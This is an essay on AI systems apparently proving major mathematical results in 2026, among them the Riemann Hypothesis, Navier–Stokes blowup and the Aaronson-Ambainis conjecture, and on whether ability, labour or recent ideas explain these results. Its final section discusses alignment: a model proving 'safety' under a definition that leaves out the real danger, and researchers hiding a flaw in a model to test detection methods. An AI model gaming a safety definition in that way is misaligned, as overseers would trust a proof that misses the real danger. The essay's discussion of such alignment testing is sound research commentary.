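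Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try them on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

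He gives one example. In the 20th century, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis. The proof depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered using a chain of theta lifts instead, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to X would need a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

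The proof also uses much older mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide from 2026, lists Galois representations and methods related to Iwasawa theory, both of which were important in Wiles's proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that one number theorist told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

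Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026) quotes Alpöge recalling that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later, and tried to become familiar with every tool that might help. Few people could learn that much. With Claude he needed much less time. His timeline of the advances that led to the proof covers 41 days, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November.

It is unclear how much of this was due to Alpöge. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist's blog post (Persiflage, 2026), says that Alpöge may have got more new theorems out of AI than any other individual. The post credits both his skill and his access to better models and more computing power, but doesn't establish how much each contributed. A company could find out by giving the same model and budget to several other number theorists.

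### A hundred agent-years in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official version of the problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, allows a proof of blowup to include a smooth outside force on the fluid. Live Science compares this to flicking a spinning top to see whether it falls over.

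Most experts ignored the force because they assumed it made no difference. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that it might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge took up their approach about a year before the solution, using AI to work through the possibilities. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

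On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours proved blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It told groups of agents to try different approaches, and later passed the most useful findings between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved that blowup can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

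The rumour turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster doubts that a model given only the problem statement would have arrived at this approach within days, since almost nobody else was working on it. OpenAI replies that it gave its agents every official version of the problem, and that neither the agents nor its researchers saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

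The dispute affects what we can learn from the case, because if the agents borrowed the method, they contributed less of the solution. Even if they borrowed nothing from Buckmaster and Alpöge, they could read a saved copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Even a rumour is useful, because it suggests that an expensive attempt is likely to succeed.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours. This is about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. These figures are rough because OpenAI gives only an approximate number of agents, moved some of them in partway through, and switched to a further-trained model before the end.

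One agent working alone might have needed less than 100 years, because 10,000 agents duplicate some of one another's work. The table applies the parallelization penalty, λ, to the run.

| λ | Agents' combined effect, in single agents | Time one agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 10,000 | 100 years |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1 year |

In every row, parallel labour replaces a great deal of calendar time. This was possible because no chain of dependent steps between the agents' starting point and the proof took longer than 88 hours. The agents' speed helped keep the chains that short. Together they wrote about 130 billion tokens, or some 10 million words per agent, which is about 12 times as much as a person could say aloud in 88 hours without stopping. If people think about as fast as they talk, a chain of steps that took the agents the whole run would take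 a person about half a year of eight-hour days.

The earlier steps had taken much longer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing their approach for several years. The run can't show whether 10,000 agents would have found that approach in another few days if nobody had published it.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. They found that the answer depends on a problem about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input's bits. They conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it.

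If that is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on nearly all random inputs. It repeatedly reads whichever unread bit has the most influence, given what it has read so far, until no unread bit matters much. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer without needing exponentially more reads than the quantum computer did.

A startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used its research system with an unreleased Anthropic model to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day. The proof builds on ideas from several earlier mathematicians. Four Stanford researchers had settled an important special case in August, a few months earlier.

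Of the 2026 cases, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is the one people seem to have been closest to proving without AI. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks they would very likely have found a proof with "some more years". Some experts and graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture. But the proof can't have been easy for AI either, because the hundreds of AI results that OpenAI had released in October did not include it, and Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had tried.

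### Ability, labour or good timing

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on that proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. If so, human ability may have been what limited progress in mathematics. Alpöge's awe at Claude's suggestions supports this, since he is an expert who had prepared for the problem since his student days.

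A stronger mathematician's success doesn't show that weaker ones would never have succeeded. People have understood the proofs of the 3/8 result and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so the ideas in them are not beyond human minds. Finding those ideas may have been very unlikely in any one year. Nobody yet understands the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson expects understanding it to take years.

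A shortage of mathematicians is a plausible reason the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture stayed open, since a few more years of the same work might have been enough to settle it. It is a poor explanation for the Euler result. A hundred agents working for 50 hours put in 5,000 agent-hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Even if each agent-hour was worth 12 human hours, the total would be only 30 years, and mathematicians had surely spent more than that on the problem. The agents must have had some other advantage, such as greater ability or a better starting point.

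The ideas may also have been nearly ready. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs seem to use similar techniques. When two groups make the same discovery at about the same time, earlier work had probably brought it within reach. However, the two companies' models learned from much the same literature and have improved at a similar pace, so they might also have become good enough at the same time. OpenAI might already have had its proof and released it in response to Anthropic's.

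Saying that a problem was "nearly ready" to be solved can also explain too much, because the same could be said of most theorems. William Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of theorems use mathematics that people already know. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on earlier discoveries too, but he still needed seven years and an idea that nobody else had found.

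We also hear mostly about the problems that AI solves. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and concentrated on the one that looked most promising, so its success is weak evidence of how hard a typical famous problem is. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because people had named it in advance as the sign of dangerously capable AI, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. As recently as July, forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the proof appeared they still expected it in 2035.

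AI companies could test the three explanations by repeating these projects with one thing changed.

| Trial | Expected result if ability was missing | If labour was missing | If recent ideas were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much weaker model, with as many agents and the same papers | Fails | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| The same model, with very few agents and the same time limit | Probably succeeds | Fails | Probably succeeds |
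| The same model and number of agents, without the last ten years' papers | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Several things may have been missing at once, in which case the model would fail more than one trial. For the third trial, companies would have to train a model without the recent papers or any later papers that describe the solution, because telling a trained model to ignore ideas it has already learned doesn't remove them.

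Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer and succeeded in the autumn. The two attempts make a poor natural experiment because, between them, new results had appeared, Alpöge had contributed his plan, and Claude itself may have improved.

### P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists (P ≠ NP), but the problem was still open on 3 December 2026.

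Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The day before, OpenAI had released a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers must grow at least roughly as the 9/4 power of the tables' width, whatever the method. A proof of P ≠ NP would also have to rule out every possible fast method, and Aaronson had never expected the multiplication problem to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

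Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, agrees that P ≠ NP but writes, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says giving AI the problem is like having many cavemen work together to get to the moon, because there is too much to do on the way. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

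A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months or days, so Fortnow would have to be equally confident that people would fail for centuries. The reader cited Johannes Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it must once have seemed hopeless, because a proof has to rule out every other arrangement, but people eventually proved it.

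People with much the same brains as cavemen reached the moon, but it took them tens of thousands of years. Fortnow's comparison therefore works best as an argument about a long chain of missing steps. The reader assumes that AI could work through such a chain quickly, which may be right in mathematics, where no step has to wait for a rocket to be built or a clinical trial to finish. If companies spend thousands of agent-years on P versus NP and still fail, a shortage of labour will become a poor explanation for its difficulty. An early proof that contained new techniques would count against Fortnow's view that AI can't find them.

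### Problems without an automatic check

All these 2026 solutions came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that Alpöge released only computer code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at ten pages a day would take 68 years, but the Lean community confirmed the result the next day.

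The check also catches mistakes that AI still makes. When the Riemann proof appeared, Aaronson noted that people had retracted several AI results without a Lean certificate but none with one. Computers can now check older work as well, since Anthropic has used AI to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form they can verify.

Even in mathematics, people have to check that the statement in the code means what they think it means. That is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the 19th century. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement of what they need to prove. An AI system could correctly prove that a superintelligence is "safe" under a definition that leaves out the real danger. In philosophy, people often disagree even about what would count as an answer.

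In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is probably partly because a company can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", and thinks this includes making AI better at making AI. If he is right, AI could speed up capabilities research far more than the parts of alignment that nobody can test.

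In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Josh Snider (2026) agrees that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research but doesn't think the proof makes a catastrophe more likely. Snider considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world by itself. That order helps if the research ability extends to alignment, or if enough alignment problems have reliable tests. Some do. For example, researchers can hide a flaw in a model and see whether a new method finds it.

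The mathematical cases are some evidence against treating long failure as a sign that a problem is impossible. They are much weaker evidence about whether alignment researchers could recognise a solution, because Lean checked the proofs. To find out how much that matters, someone could collect correct and incorrect AI-written proofs and ask human experts and other AI systems to judge them without seeing Lean's results. If the reviewers often accepted incorrect proofs, there would be little reason to trust their judgement in alignment or philosophy, where the rules are less clear than in mathematics.
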